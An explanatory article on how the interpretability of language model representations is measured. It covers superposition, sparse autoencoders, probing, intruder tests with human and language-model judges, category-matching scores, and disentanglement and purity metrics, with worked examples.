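# How the interpretability of language model representations is measured

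## What is being measured when a representation is called interpretable?

Interpretability research studies how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs. In a language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, much of this work concerns the *representation*, which is the vector, or list of numbers, that the model computes for a piece of text at a given layer. Researchers have proposed many metrics for how well a person can find out what those numbers stand for. Each metric takes a representation, or part of one, and returns a score, but the scores do not all measure the same property. For example, how easily a person can label a unit of the model does not determine whether that unit affects what the model writes.

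### From tokens to logits

Most current language models are transformers, which process text as tokens (words or pieces of words). *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the computation for each token as a running sum of vectors, called the *residual stream*. The sum starts with the token's row in a large table, the embedding matrix. Every layer then adds to it twice, once from attention heads and once from a feedforward block. The attention heads bring in information from the vectors of earlier tokens, so the vector for "bank" can differ between a text about rivers and a text about loans. The feedforward block multiplies the vector by one matrix, applies a simple non-linear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix. The outputs of the non-linear function are called *neurons*.

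After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector by one more matrix, the unembedding, to get a number called a *logit* for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities for the next token. If one token's logit is 2 higher than another's, the first token is e², or about 7.4, times as likely.

A metric scores a *unit*, which may be one number in the vector (a dimension), a neuron, or a direction (a weighted combination of all the numbers). The choice of unit matters. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) explains that one could transform every vector in a representation such as a word embedding, undo the transformation in the weights that come next, and have a model that behaves identically but whose dimensions are all different. The same is true of the residual stream, so there is no reason to expect any given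 dimension of it to mean anything. Neurons are more likely to be meaningful because the non-linear function acts on each of them separately, which somewhat favours aligning them with *concepts*, coherent ideas a person can recognise and name, such as month names or French text.

### Why single neurons mix concepts

The incentive often fails. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Such a neuron is called *polysemantic*, while one that responds to a single concept is called *monosemantic*.

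The usual explanation is *superposition*: the model has more concepts to represent than its vectors have dimensions, and makes room by letting their directions overlap. Two dimensions are enough to see how. Take three concepts, month names, French text and legal citations, and give them directions that point to the corners of an equilateral triangle:

- month names: (1, 0)
- French text: (−0.5, 0.87)
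- legal citations: (−0.5, −0.87)

Multiplying a vector by a concept's direction, number by number, and adding up the products gives a reading for that concept. On an English month name the vector is (1, 0), and the three readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. The common non-linear function ReLU sets negative readings to zero, which leaves only "month names". On the French word "octobre" the vector is (0.5, 0.87), and months and French are both present but each reads 0.5, half its true strength. If all three concepts occur at once, their directions cancel and the vector is zero. The scheme therefore works as long as the concepts rarely occur together. Neither dimension corresponds to a single concept. The first is positive for months and negative for the other two, and the second separates French from legal text but is zero for months.

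Elhage and colleagues trained tiny networks on artificial data to see whether they would learn such arrangements on their own. Each network was trained to compress a long list of concept strengths x into a short vector h = Wx and reconstruct the list as ReLU(Wᵀh + b). When the concepts were present most of the time, the network gave the most important ones a dimension each and dropped the rest. When the concepts were rare, it represented more of them than it had dimensions. For three equally important and rare concepts in two dimensions, the best arrangement is the triangle, in which each concept gets two thirds of a dimension. Elhage and colleagues say it is unclear how much of this carries over to real networks, although Ferrando and colleagues cite evidence of superposition in the early layers of a real language model.

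Superposition cannot fully explain polysemantic neurons either. Bricken and colleagues imagine a model with a single neuron that is either on or off, and four concepts that never occur together, each calling for a different next token. If the neuron is on for only one concept, the average training loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it is on for two, the loss falls to ln 2, about 0.69. Training therefore favours a polysemantic neuron even though the model has no overlapping directions.

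### Sparse autoencoders

If the concepts lie along directions that no neuron follows, one can try to learn the directions. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a second, smaller network that does this. In the version that Bricken and colleagues used, the encoder turns a representation x into a long list of activations f, and the decoder rebuilds x from them:

f(x) = ReLU(Wₑ(x − b) + c)

x̂ = b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + … + fₘ(x)dₘ

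Here Wₑ is the encoder's weight matrix, b and c are constant vectors, x̂ is the reconstruction, and d₁ to dₘ are the directions in the SAE's dictionary. Each entry of the dictionary is a *latent*. Training minimises the squared difference between x and x̂ plus a penalty on the sum of the activations. The penalty pushes most activations to zero on any given token. The dictionary that Bricken and colleagues studied most closely used 4,096 latents to represent the activity of 512 neurons.

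The activation fᵢ(x) measures how strongly latent i is present in a representation, and it changes from token to token. The direction dᵢ is fixed, and it is what the latent contributes to the reconstruction whenever it is active. Researchers usually judge what activates a latent by collecting texts where fᵢ is high. To guess at its effect, they often multiply dᵢ by the unembedding, a technique called the logit lens, and look at which tokens score highest. The training objective does not make a latent's effect agree with what activates it, because the objective refers only to the reconstruction and never to the model's output.

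### Recognisable, readable, used

People who call a unit interpretable may mean that a person can recognise what it stands for from the texts on which it is active. They may mean that information about a concept can be read from its activation values, whether or not anyone could recognise the concept by eye. Or they may mean that the model uses this information to produce its output. A hypothetical unit that is active on month names shows how one of these can be true without the others.

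Suppose the unit is active on one month name in fifty, with no pattern to which, and on nothing else. Every text in which it is active contains a month, so the unit is recognisable and anyone would label it "month names". But it is nearly useless as a source of information about months, because it is inactive for forty-nine months in fifty, and its inactivity is almost no evidence that a month is absent. If later layers also get their information about months from elsewhere, setting the unit to zero doesn't change the logits.

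The unit could instead take a value between 2 and 3 on every month name, above 3 on a jumble of brackets, surnames and chess moves, and below 2 on all other text. Someone who inspects the strongest examples would see only the jumble, but a program that is allowed to search for a range of values could find every month name without error. As before, later layers don't necessarily use this information.

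The standard tool for this kind of reading is the *probe*, a small classifier that a researcher trains to predict some property of the text from the representation. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, identifies the method's main weakness: the researcher trains the probe separately, after the model is finished, so a good result shows that the representation correlates with the property but not whether the model uses the property in its predictions. In an experiment in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020), the data contained a property that varied as random noise, unrelated to the task, and probes still recovered it from the model's representations well above chance. The philosopher Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, uses the comparison of a map of Toronto, which carries information about the streets and also about the type of ink available at the factory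 where it was printed. Only the streets matter to someone navigating by the map. Yetman would not call a state a "representation" merely because it carries information, whereas machine-learning researchers use the word for almost any vector inside a network.

The third case is harder to construct, because a model can only use information that is in its vectors, but a particular method can still fail to find that information. Suppose two units are each either on or off, and a token is a month name exactly when one is on and the other is off. Each unit alone is on for half of all month names and half of all other tokens, so its examples look like random text and its value doesn't help identify month names. A linear probe fails even when given both values, because it can only weigh and add them. Yet a later feedforward block can combine the two and raise the logits of day numbers after "October".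 Switching either unit off removes that ability for half of all months. Each unit therefore matters to the output, but neither a person reading a list of its examples nor a simple probe would identify it.

Real latents show a milder version of the same separation. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, gave latents from Google's Gemma 2 models two scores. The input score is the share of a latent's most strongly activating tokens that also appear among its top 20 logit-lens tokens. The output score measures how far the highest-ranked of those 20 tokens rises in rank and probability when the latent is amplified on a neutral prompt. Latents rarely scored high on both. One latent, active on the word "primary", had an input score of 0.82 and an output score of about 0.000005. Another, whose top logit-lens tokens were forms of "hair", had an input score of 0 and an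 output score of 0.81, and amplifying it by the right amount made the model write fluently about a girl's hair.

The "primary" latent has an intelligible effect on the model that the output score misses. When Arad and colleagues amplified the latent strongly, the model wrote "school" over and over, as if the previous word had been "primary", but the score covers only the latent's own tokens. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, avoid this problem by recording the whole change in the logits. They removed the same latent from many different contexts in Gemma-2-2B, using three kinds of SAE with about 65,000 latents each, and compared the changes. Few latents had the same effect everywhere. The effects varied most for latents associated with copying or following a rule given in the prompt, which makes sense because a latent that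 helps to copy a date will favour "March" in one text and "June" in the next. A single number may therefore not be enough even to describe whether a latent is used.

### People and formulas

Many papers start from the definition of interpretability in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017), which is the ability "to explain or to present in understandable terms to a human". Doshi-Velez and Kim sort evaluations by how closely they involve people. In the most demanding kind, experts use the explanation in their real work, as when doctors make diagnoses. A less demanding kind gives lay people a simplified task. Their example is the intruder test, in which a judge has to find the item that does not belong. The least demanding kind uses a formula instead of people, such as a count of the terms in a model. Doshi-Velez and Kim think formulas are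 most appropriate where experiments with people have already shown that the formula tracks understanding, and they ask that a paper's claim match its type of evaluation.

This advice is sound for recognisability, where a formula can only stand in for a person. It applies less well to the other two properties. Whether a probe can recover month names and whether the logits change when a researcher deletes a latent are numerical questions, so a formula is the proper way to answer them. It is a mistake to report such results as evidence that people understand the unit.

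Using language models as judges complicates the division. In a common test, a model reads a written description of a unit and predicts where the unit is active. Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, object that a high score may reflect the judge's skill at spotting patterns as much as the quality of the description. Such a score should be grouped with the formulas until someone has compared the judge with people on the same items.

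### What a score has to come with

A bare number such as 0.8 means little unless the reader also knows five things about how it arose.

The reader needs to know which unit was tested, including its layer, and on what data. A unit can look as if it stands for one concept in its strongest examples and for something else at moderate activations, so a test on the top ten texts doesn't measure the same thing as a test on the whole range. The data can also reveal the answer through structural shortcuts. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) is about such shortcuts in the evaluation sets behind automated scores, which researchers use to rank SAEs. The reader also needs to know whether the judge was a person, a language model or a probe, and if it was a probe, how powerful it was.

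Belinkov imagines a probe that scores 87.8 and asks whether that is high or low. The answer depends on the chance level, the score that guessing would get. If one token in 500 is a month name, a probe that always answers "not a month" is right 99.8% of the time, while a judge who guesses which of five words is the odd one out is right 20% of the time. Networks with random weights are a further check, since probes can extract a good deal even from them.

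The rule for averaging over units gets the least attention and can change the result as much as any of the others. An early study scored descriptions of all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, and only about 1,000 reached 0.8 on a scale up to 1, according to Feldhus and Kopf. A gallery of the best neurons and an average over all of them would give opposite impressions of the same model. Excluding units has a similar effect. Hoang and colleagues analyzed latents tied to facts about cities and kept only those that were active in at least eight contexts. This left 7,715 of 12,900 latents (60%) for one kind of SAE but 1,167 of 2,828 (41%) for another, so an average over the remaining latents covers a larger share of the first set than of the second.

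## Can people tell which example does not belong?

An odd-one-out puzzle can test whether people recognise what a unit responds to. A researcher takes examples on which the unit is active, adds one on which it is not (the *intruder*), shuffles them and asks a judge which one does not belong. The intruder stands out if the unit's own examples have something visible in common; otherwise, the judge has to guess. Nobody has to describe what the unit responds to, so the result doesn't depend on how well someone writes descriptions.

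### From topics to vector dimensions

*Reading Tea Leaves* (Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2009) introduced the test for topic models. A topic model finds recurring themes in a collection of documents, and each theme, or topic, is a list of probabilities for the words in the vocabulary. The researchers took the five most probable words of a topic and added a sixth from elsewhere, called the intruder. Most people see at once that "apple" is the intruder among dog, cat, horse, apple, pig and cow, but the set car, teacher, platypus, agile, blue and Zaire has no obvious intruder. Eight workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, answered each question, and the topic's score was the share of them who picked the intruder.

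The same procedure works for one dimension of a word embedding, a table that gives every word a single fixed vector. In Faruqui, Tsvetkov and colleagues (2015), in *Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations*, the researchers rank all words by their value on the dimension, take the top four and add a fifth from the bottom half of the ranking. One of their questions consists of these words:

naval, industrial, technological, marine, identity

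The intruder is "identity". A judge might pick it because the other four words have to do with ships and industry, or only because it is the one word that can't be an adjective, but the score is the same either way.

Since guessing among five words already gives 20%, raw accuracy flatters a bad unit. To correct for this, suppose that judges recognise the intruder in a share p of the questions and guess in the rest. If c is the chance level, their accuracy a will be

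a = p + (1 − p)c, so p = (a − c) / (1 − c)

An accuracy of 71% with five words then means that judges recognised the intruder in (0.71 − 0.20) / 0.80, or about 64%, of the questions. An accuracy of 20% means that they recognised it in none.

The correction assumes that judges who don't see the answer spread their guesses evenly, but they often don't. One topic in the experiment by Chang and colleagues had the top words committee, legislation, proposal, republican and taxis. Seven of the eight workers chose "taxis", one of the topic's own words, so the topic scored below chance even though its other four words are plainly about politics. A score that low is a sign that the judges saw a pattern and the unit departed from it, not that there was no pattern.

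### Choosing the intruder

An intruder must be a word that the unit does not respond to, but a word chosen only for that reason may be so rare or strange that judges reject it without looking at the others. Chang and colleagues therefore chose intruders that had a low probability in the topic being tested and a high probability in another topic. For word vectors, Faruqui and colleagues required intruders to be in the bottom half of the dimension being tested and in the top 10% of another dimension.

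This makes a unit's score depend on the other units. If the intruder comes from a closely related unit, the question is hard even when the unit being tested is coherent. Chang and colleagues suspected that this had happened in their own experiment. They compared three kinds of topic model, and the one that explicitly represents correlations between topics was usually the best at predicting unseen documents but did worst with the judges. The scores alone don't show whether its topics were less coherent or its intruders came from neighbouring topics and nearly fitted.

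The judges' knowledge matters too. Chang and colleagues removed proper nouns from their documents because early trials had demanded too much encyclopedic knowledge. Prouteau, Dugué and Guillot (2024), in *From Communities to Interpretable Network and Word Embedding*, likewise removed most names from a French version of the test, built from several decades of news. Removing names is fair to the judges, but the scores then don't cover units that stand for particular people or places.

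Prouteau and colleagues also changed the answers judges can give. Each question has three top words and an intruder, and judges can say they are sure which word is the intruder, hesitate between two words, or find all the words coherent. The last option is useful because an intruder sometimes fits the top words by accident, and a forced choice would count that as a failure of the unit.

### Sparse and dense word vectors

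Ordinary word vectors are dense, meaning nearly all their numbers are nonzero. In a sparse vector most numbers are zero, and researchers hoped that each of the few remaining ones would have a recognisable meaning. Murphy, Talukdar and Mitchell used the intruder test on sparse word vectors in 2012, and later work largely adopted their way of choosing intruders.

Faruqui and colleagues took four existing sets of dense vectors, with 48 to 300 dimensions, and rewrote each vector as a sum of a few directions from a learned dictionary, much as an SAE does. The resulting vectors were ten to twenty times as long and more than 90% zeros. From each dense set and each sparse set, they tested the 25 dimensions whose values varied most across the vocabulary, which made 100 questions for each kind of vector. Three judges answered all the questions. Individual judges got 53% to 61% right on dense vectors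 and 70% to 72% right on sparse ones.

Subramanian, Pruthi and colleagues (2017), in *SPINE*, trained an early sparse autoencoder on two popular sets of word vectors, GloVe and word2vec. They drew 300 of its 1,000 dimensions at random, put each question to three Mechanical Turk workers and took the majority answer. Templeton (2020), in *Word Equations*, used the vectors of about 3,000 ordinary words as the dictionary instead of learning one, so each dimension has a word as its label. Three workers again answered each question, and their accuracy rose from 80% to 84% when they saw the label as a hint.

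| Test | Vectors | Dimensions | Accuracy | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faruqui and colleagues | dense, four sets | 48–300 | 57% | 46% |
| | Faruqui's sparse method | 500–3,000 | 71% | 64% |
| Subramanian and colleagues | dense (GloVe) | 300 | 23% | 4% |
| | Faruqui's sparse method | 1,000 | 28% | 10% |
| | SPINE | 1,000 | 68% | 60% |
| Templeton | dense (fastText) | 300 | 31% | 14% |
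| | Faruqui's sparse method | 3,000 | 77% | 71% |
| | words as dictionary, no hint | about 3,000 | 80% | 75% |

Sparse vectors scored higher than dense ones in all three experiments. Starting from word2vec, Subramanian and colleagues found the same order, with 26% for the dense vectors, 42% for Faruqui's method and 75% for SPINE.

Absolute scores differ widely, even between tests of the same name. Faruqui's method scored 71%, 28% and 77% in three of them. Subramanian and colleagues sampled dimensions at random, whereas Faruqui and colleagues took the most variable ones. Subramanian and colleagues also gave the method a smaller dictionary than the original experiment used for GloVe. Templeton used only lowercase words from the 20,000 most frequent, which judges are more likely to know. Taking a majority vote raises scores, so it can't explain the 28%. If three judges each find the intruder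 60% of the time, independently and with their errors spread evenly over the other words, the vote will find it 72% of the time.

Part of SPINE's lead may also come from tuning. Subramanian and colleagues chose its settings using an automatic measure of how coherent the top words are, which gave it an advantage in a test of coherence. They ran the rival method with its inventors' recommended settings, which came from a different task.

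### Measuring distance instead of asking people

Human judges are slow and cost money. Sun, Guo and colleagues (2016), in *Sparse Word Embeddings Using l1 Regularized Online Learning*, replaced them with a calculation. For each dimension i they take the top five words and an intruder and compute two averages. Intraᵢ is the average distance between the vectors of two top words, and Interᵢ is the average distance from the intruder to a top word. The score is the ratio of the two, averaged over all d dimensions:

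DistRatio = (1/d) × (Inter₁/Intra₁ + Inter₂/Intra₂ + … + Inter_d/Intra_d)

A ratio of 1 means the intruder is as far from the top words as they are from one another. Dense vectors scored between 1.07 and 1.12, and sparse ones between 1.24 and 1.55. The method of Murphy and colleagues, which also forbids negative values, scored highest.

The ranking agrees with the human experiments, but the ratio has a weakness that human judgments do not, because its distances are calculated from the vectors being tested. Suppose every vector has length 1 and the top five words have nothing in common except a high value on dimension i, which accounts for a share s of each word's squared length. If the intruder shares nothing with them, the ratio is 1/√(1 − s). This is 1.02 for a dense vector with s = 1/30 and 1.41 for a sparse vector with s = 1/2. Sparse vectors can therefore score higher just because they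 concentrate their length in fewer dimensions, whether or not a person would find the top words coherent.

Comparisons within a single space are safer. Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira (2023), in *Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA*, applied the ratio to several transformed versions of one set of 300-dimensional word vectors. One was independent component analysis (ICA), which rotates the vectors until the values along each axis are as far from a bell curve as possible. ICA scored 1.57, against 1.13 for principal component analysis (PCA), which orders axes by how much the data vary along them. The rescaled PCA version and the ICA version differ only by a rotation, which does not change the distances between points, so the gap comes from which words rank highest on each axis. The top words on the ICA axes lie close together in the space, but the ratio does not show whether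 a person would see why they belong together.

### Language models as judges

Musil and Mareček (2022), in *Exploring Interpretability of Independent Components of Word Embeddings*, gave the same kind of question to people and to language models. They compared 512-dimensional word2vec vectors with 512 independent components of those vectors. The sign of a component is arbitrary, so they tested the words at both ends of each one, giving 1,024 questions for each type of vector. On average, three people found the intruder in 31% of the word2vec questions and 42% of the independent component questions. These scores are low partly because most components are coherent at one end only. A judge who got every question right for one end and guessed for the other would score 60%.

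On the ICA questions, all three annotators agreed on the right word 190 times and on the same wrong word 82 times. On the word2vec questions, they agreed on the right word 90 times and on the same wrong word 120 times. As with "taxis", people often see a pattern in a list that does not come from the model.

GPT-3.5, the language model that Musil and Mareček used first, chose words at certain positions in the list more often than others. They corrected for this by asking each question five times, rotating the words so the intruder appeared in each position once. They counted the intruder as found if the model picked it at least three times. GPT-3.5 then found 28% of the word2vec intruders and 46% of the ICA ones. GPT-4, which came out after the study first appeared, found 27% and 51%.

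The models and the people ranked the two kinds of vector in the same order, but their percentages are not directly comparable. People would be right on 20% of questions by chance. A model that guesses at random each time would pass the three-out-of-five rule on about 6% of questions, while one that repeats its first random choice, wherever that word appears in the list, would pass on 20%. The models also saw four words drawn at random from a unit's top 20, while people saw the top four. Totals over all units don't show whether people and models find the *same* units coherent, which is what matters if models are to replace people.

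### Whole passages and SAE latents

In a language model, the vector for a token depends on the text before it, so a single word is a poor example for a unit. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, therefore used passages of 32 tokens. They trained four SAEs on the output of feedforward blocks at four layers of SmolLM2 135M, a language model with 135 million parameters. Each SAE allowed 32 latents to be active at a time.

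Each question consists of four passages that activate the latent and one "intruder" that does not. The intruder comes from passages that activate other latents. In the four passages, the tokens on which the latent is active are highlighted. In the intruder, about as many tokens are highlighted, but they are chosen at random. Otherwise, a judge could find the intruder by looking for the passage with no highlighting.

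Paulo and Belrose also dropped the restriction to the strongest examples. They divided each latent's activations into ten equal groups by strength, or deciles, and drew all four activating passages for a question from the same decile. A latent's score is the average accuracy across its deciles, so weak activations count as much as strong ones.

The human judges were Paulo and Belrose themselves. They usually answered 10 to 20 questions for each of 56 latents, in mixed order and without knowing the activation decile. Their accuracy averaged 65%, or 56% after correction for chance. It was above 80% for a third of the latents and below 30% for one in seven. Accuracy was 78% in the highest deciles and fell for weaker activations, but it stayed above chance. For the most interpretable latents, it remained above 75% even in the lowest deciles.

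Outsiders might score below 65%, because people who build SAEs and design the test know what latents tend to look like. Scores for individual latents are also imprecise. With ten questions and a true accuracy of 65%, the standard error is 15 percentage points, enough to make a mediocre latent look good.

Claude Sonnet 3.5, a language model from Anthropic, answered 50 questions on each of the same latents. Its scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.85 with the human scores. This measure compares only how the two sets of scores rank the latents. On a smaller set of 40 latents with three to five questions each, two people's scores had a correlation of 0.87 with each other, while Claude's had a correlation of 0.86 with one person's and 0.69 with the other's.

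Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest model that Paulo and Belrose tried, found the intruder only 27% of the time, and its scores had a correlation of 0.64 with the human ones. The scores of the four larger models had correlations of 0.77 to 0.84 with the human scores and 0.85 to 0.91 with one another. Part of this difference must be noise, because the human scores rest on far fewer questions, but the models may also respond in similar ways that people do not. Agreement among several models is therefore weak evidence that people would agree with them.

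Paulo and Belrose found it easier than Claude did to spot the intruder for most latents. They find this reassuring because it suggests that Claude was not using convoluted patterns that people can't see. But the result applies only to Claude. GPT-4 found more ICA intruders than the people in Musil and Mareček's experiment. A stronger judge could give high scores to latents that no person would recognise, so researchers need to repeat the comparison with people whenever they change the judge.

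#### Does a latent mean the same thing at every strength?

In a variant of the test, all five passages activate the latent, but one comes from a different activation decile. If a latent only marks the presence of one concept, strong and weak examples should look alike and the judge should be right 20% of the time. Llama 3.1 70B was right 51% of the time when four passages came from the highest decile and the intruder came from the lowest. Paulo and Belrose conclude that most latents are not both monosemantic and simply on or off.

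In the reverse arrangement, with one strong passage among four weak ones, accuracy was about 13%, which is below chance. This is likely because the strong passage looks the most typical of the five, so the judge picks one of the weak ones. If so, weak activations are more varied than strong ones and include the latent's main concept along with other things.

#### A cheaper score from text embeddings

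Paulo and Belrose also tried to do without a large model. Their *example embedding score* uses a model with 22 million parameters that turns each passage into one vector. For a new passage q, the method computes

Δ(q) = average similarity to activating passages − average similarity to non-activating passages

where similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. If the latent's examples resemble one another, Δ should be higher for a new activating passage than for a non-activating one. The score is the probability that this is so for a random pair, known as the AUROC, with 0.5 for chance and 1 for perfect separation.

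The method is fast, but its scores had a Pearson correlation of only 0.48 with the human intruder scores, compared with 0.84 for Claude's. Paulo and Belrose argue convincingly that the small model summarises the whole passage and is unlikely to interpret the marks around the active tokens, so it barely detects a latent that responds to one particular word in otherwise varied texts. The method could still be used to sort large numbers of latents roughly, but a low score does not show that a latent is uninterpretable.

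### Where the test misleads

The judge sees only examples on which the unit is active, plus one intruder. The hypothetical unit that responds to one month name in fifty would therefore get a perfect score. Sampling by decile doesn't help, because the other forty-nine month names don't activate the unit and so aren't in any decile.

A poor score can also mislead, because a unit that responds to two clear concepts can score as badly as a unit that responds to one vague concept. Suppose a unit responds equally often to two clear but unrelated concepts. Four random examples will all come from the same concept only one time in eight. Half the time they split three to one, and a judge may mistake the single example for the intruder. In the remaining cases there are two pairs, and the intruder is the only item without a partner, which a clever judge may notice. The unit's score will therefore be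 mediocre.

The word-level test also needs several words per concept. Subramanian and colleagues call vectors with one dimension for every word in the vocabulary, an extreme case, highly interpretable. But each dimension would have only one real top word, and the other three would be arbitrary words with a value of zero, so judges would do no better than chance.

Passages have the opposite problem, because one repeated word can be enough to identify the intruder. For the latent that is active on "primary", four passages would have "primary" highlighted and the fifth some random token. The judge can answer by comparing the highlighted words without reading the passages. That is fair if the latent responds to the word wherever it occurs. But a latent that responds to "primary" only in texts about elections would pass just as easily, without the judge having to notice the elections. A better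 intruder would be a passage in which "primary" is highlighted but the latent is inactive. Intruders taken from other latents' examples will seldom be like this.

Some units group texts by something other than the meaning of words. Templeton's vectors had a dimension labelled "shall", whose top words were henceforth, herein, hereafter, thereof and hereby. The dimension looked like nonsense in a classifier of film reviews, where it counted towards a positive verdict. Templeton concluded that it tracks a formal, somewhat archaic tone, which is unlikely in an angry comment on the internet. A judge could probably spot an intruder in that list, but that would not show that the judge understood what the dimension does in the classifier. Chang and colleagues told their workers to attend to meaning and ignore syntax and spelling, which suits topics but works against units for grammar or style.

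Units that depend on the wider context are even harder to judge. A latent that helps the model copy something from earlier in a prompt may be active on a date in one text and a surname in another. If the earlier occurrence is outside the 32 tokens shown, the four passages seem to the judge to have nothing in common, although the latent has the same function in all of them.

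## Does a unit match a concept that people have already labelled?

If people have already listed concepts and marked which words or texts belong to each, a program can compare every unit with every concept on the list without a judge. This comparison can identify the concept that a unit's examples share and the cases that the unit misses, which the intruder test cannot do.

### Word categories

*Semantic Structure and Interpretability of Word Embeddings* (Şenel, Utlu and colleagues, 2017) introduces such a list for word vectors. The list has 110 categories, such as metals, cooking and geography, averaging 91 words each. The paper uses it to score 300-dimensional GloVe vectors for the 50,000 most frequent words in the English Wikipedia.

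To compare dimension i with category j, which has nⱼ words, the method ranks the vocabulary by value on the dimension and takes the top λnⱼ words. The score is the percentage of the category's words that are among them:

ISᵢⱼ = 100 × |Sⱼ ∩ Vᵢ(λnⱼ)| / nⱼ

Here Sⱼ is the set of words in the category and Vᵢ(λnⱼ) is the set of top words. The method repeats the test at the bottom of the ranking, because dense vectors can also encode a concept in negative values. A dimension's score is its best result over both ends and all categories, and the vectors' overall score is the average over dimensions. λ sets how strict the test is. Şenel and colleagues suggest λ = 5, so the words of a 91-word category count if they are in the top 455.

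In a random ranking of 50,000 words, the top 455 would contain on average only 0.9% of a 91-word category. But each end of a dimension is compared with 110 categories, and only the best of the 220 results counts, so random vectors scored 5.1. Şenel and colleagues also built a set of vectors from the categories themselves, with one dimension for each, and it scored 71.3. That score is circular as evidence of interpretability, but it shows roughly how high scores go when dimensions match the categories. GloVe scored 12.0, which is much closer to the random vectors' score than to 71.3.

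A low score doesn't mean that a dimension carries no information about a category. To build the third set of vectors, Şenel and colleagues measured how differently a category's words and all other words are distributed along each GloVe dimension. They used the Bhattacharyya distance, which for two bell curves is

W = ¼ ln[¼(σ₁²/σ₀² + σ₀²/σ₁² + 2)] + ¼(μ₁ − μ₀)²/(σ₁² + σ₀²)

where μ₁ and σ₁ are the mean and standard deviation of the category's words and μ₀ and σ₀ those of the rest. On one dimension, words about cars have a mean of −0.08, close to the vocabulary's −0.04, but a standard deviation of 0.15 instead of 0.35. This gives a distance of 0.16, nearly all of it from the first term. The car words occupy a narrow band in the middle of the ranking, where neither the category score nor the intruder test looks.

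Şenel, Utlu and colleagues (2018), in *Imparting Interpretability to Word Embeddings while Preserving Semantic Structure*, compared a revised version of the score with human judgments. They trained new GloVe vectors, pushing each dimension towards a concept from Roget's Thesaurus. Five people found 28% of the intruders for ordinary GloVe dimensions and 71% for the new ones. The revised score, which uses the original 110 categories rather than the thesaurus, rose from 29 to 65. The new vectors scored higher on both measures, but the two sets differ so much that this is an easy test of whether the measures give the same ranking.

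### Overlap

The category score fixes how many top words to look at, so it doesn't show how often the unit is active on something else. Overlap scoring, which Bau, Zhou and colleagues introduced for image models in *Network Dissection* (2017), penalises such false alarms. A threshold divides the unit's activations into on and off, and the score is the *intersection over union*:

IoU = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

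For images, A is the set of pixels where the unit is active and B is the set of pixels labelled with the concept. For text, tokens can take the place of pixels. If a text contains 20 month names and a unit is active on 25 tokens, 15 of them month names, the IoU is 15/30, or 0.5. The hypothetical unit that is active on one month name in fifty would have an IoU of only 0.02.

The threshold can determine the result. If it keeps only the strongest 0.5% of activations and the concept covers 5% of tokens, even a perfect detector scores no more than 0.1.

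*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, by Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues, compares whole distributions of activations instead. Its score uses the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is zero when a unit's activations are distributed identically for two concepts and largest when the distributions don't overlap. In tests on Gemma-2-2B and DeepSeek-R1 with five datasets, SAEs separated the concepts better than the models' own units did. Such a measure would also detect the narrow band of car words.

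### Disentanglement, completeness and informativeness

A unit can match one concept well and still respond to others. In 2018, Eastwood and Williams proposed three scores that take all the labelled concepts into account. *Cross-Modal Conceptualization in Bottleneck Models* (Alukaev, Kiselev and colleagues, 2023) describes training one linear regression per concept to predict it from all the units. Each regression gives every unit an importance score for that concept. *Disentanglement* is the degree to which a unit is important for at most one concept, and *completeness* is the degree to which a concept depends on a single unit. *Informativeness* is the regressions' prediction error on new data.

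To compute a unit's disentanglement, divide its importances by their sum so that they become shares p₁ to p_K of the K concepts. Then

D = 1 − H, where H = −(p₁ log p₁ + … + p_K log p_K)

with logarithms to base K. H is the entropy of the shares. It is 0 if the unit matters for one concept only and 1 if it matters equally for all of them. Take a list of two concepts, and a unit with 0.9 of its importance for month names and 0.1 for French text. The entropy is 0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322 = 0.469 bits, so disentanglement is 0.531. A tenth of the importance in the wrong place costs almost half the score. Completeness is the same calculation in the other direction: if month names depend on one unit for 0.9 and on the other for 0.1, it is also 0.531.

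The base of the logarithm makes scores from different lists of concepts hard to compare. Adding eight concepts for which the unit has no importance changes the base from 2 to 10 and raises the unit's disentanglement from 0.531 to 0.859.

### Purity

In *Towards Robust Metrics For Concept Representation Evaluation*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2023) argue that disentanglement scores are unsuitable for concepts. Disentanglement research assumes that data arise from independent factors, such as an object's shape and colour, and treats any dependence between units as a fault. But real concepts are often correlated. For example, texts that mention a month are more likely to mention a year, so units that matched both labels perfectly would be correlated too. Many of the scores also assume that a single number represents each concept, and they can miss information hidden in small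 differences between values.

To demonstrate the last point, they generated 3,000 combinations of five mildly correlated concepts and represented them in two ways. In the pure version, a unit takes a random value between 0.95 and 1 if its concept is present and between 0 and 0.05 if it is absent. The impure version divides each of these ranges into 16 slots, one for each combination of the other four concepts, and the unit's value falls in the matching slot. Each impure unit therefore contains complete information about all five concepts. Disentanglement was 99.99% for the pure version and 99.50% for the impure one.

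Their *oracle impurity score* starts from what the labels themselves give away. A small neural network predicts each concept from each unit, and its AUROC goes into a k × k table π(units), where k is the number of concepts. A second table, π(labels), contains the results of predicting each concept from the true label of each other concept. The score is

OIS = (2/k) × ‖π(units) − π(labels)‖

where the bars stand for the square root of the sum of squared differences. Zero means that the units reveal exactly as much about other concepts as the labels do. The pure version scored 4.7% and the impure one 22.6%.

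The score separates the two versions but understates the difference. With the correlations used in the experiment, a network that read the slots perfectly would give the impure version a score of about 75%. The network used evidently recovered only part of the hidden information, so a low impurity score may just mean that the network was too weak to find the impurity.

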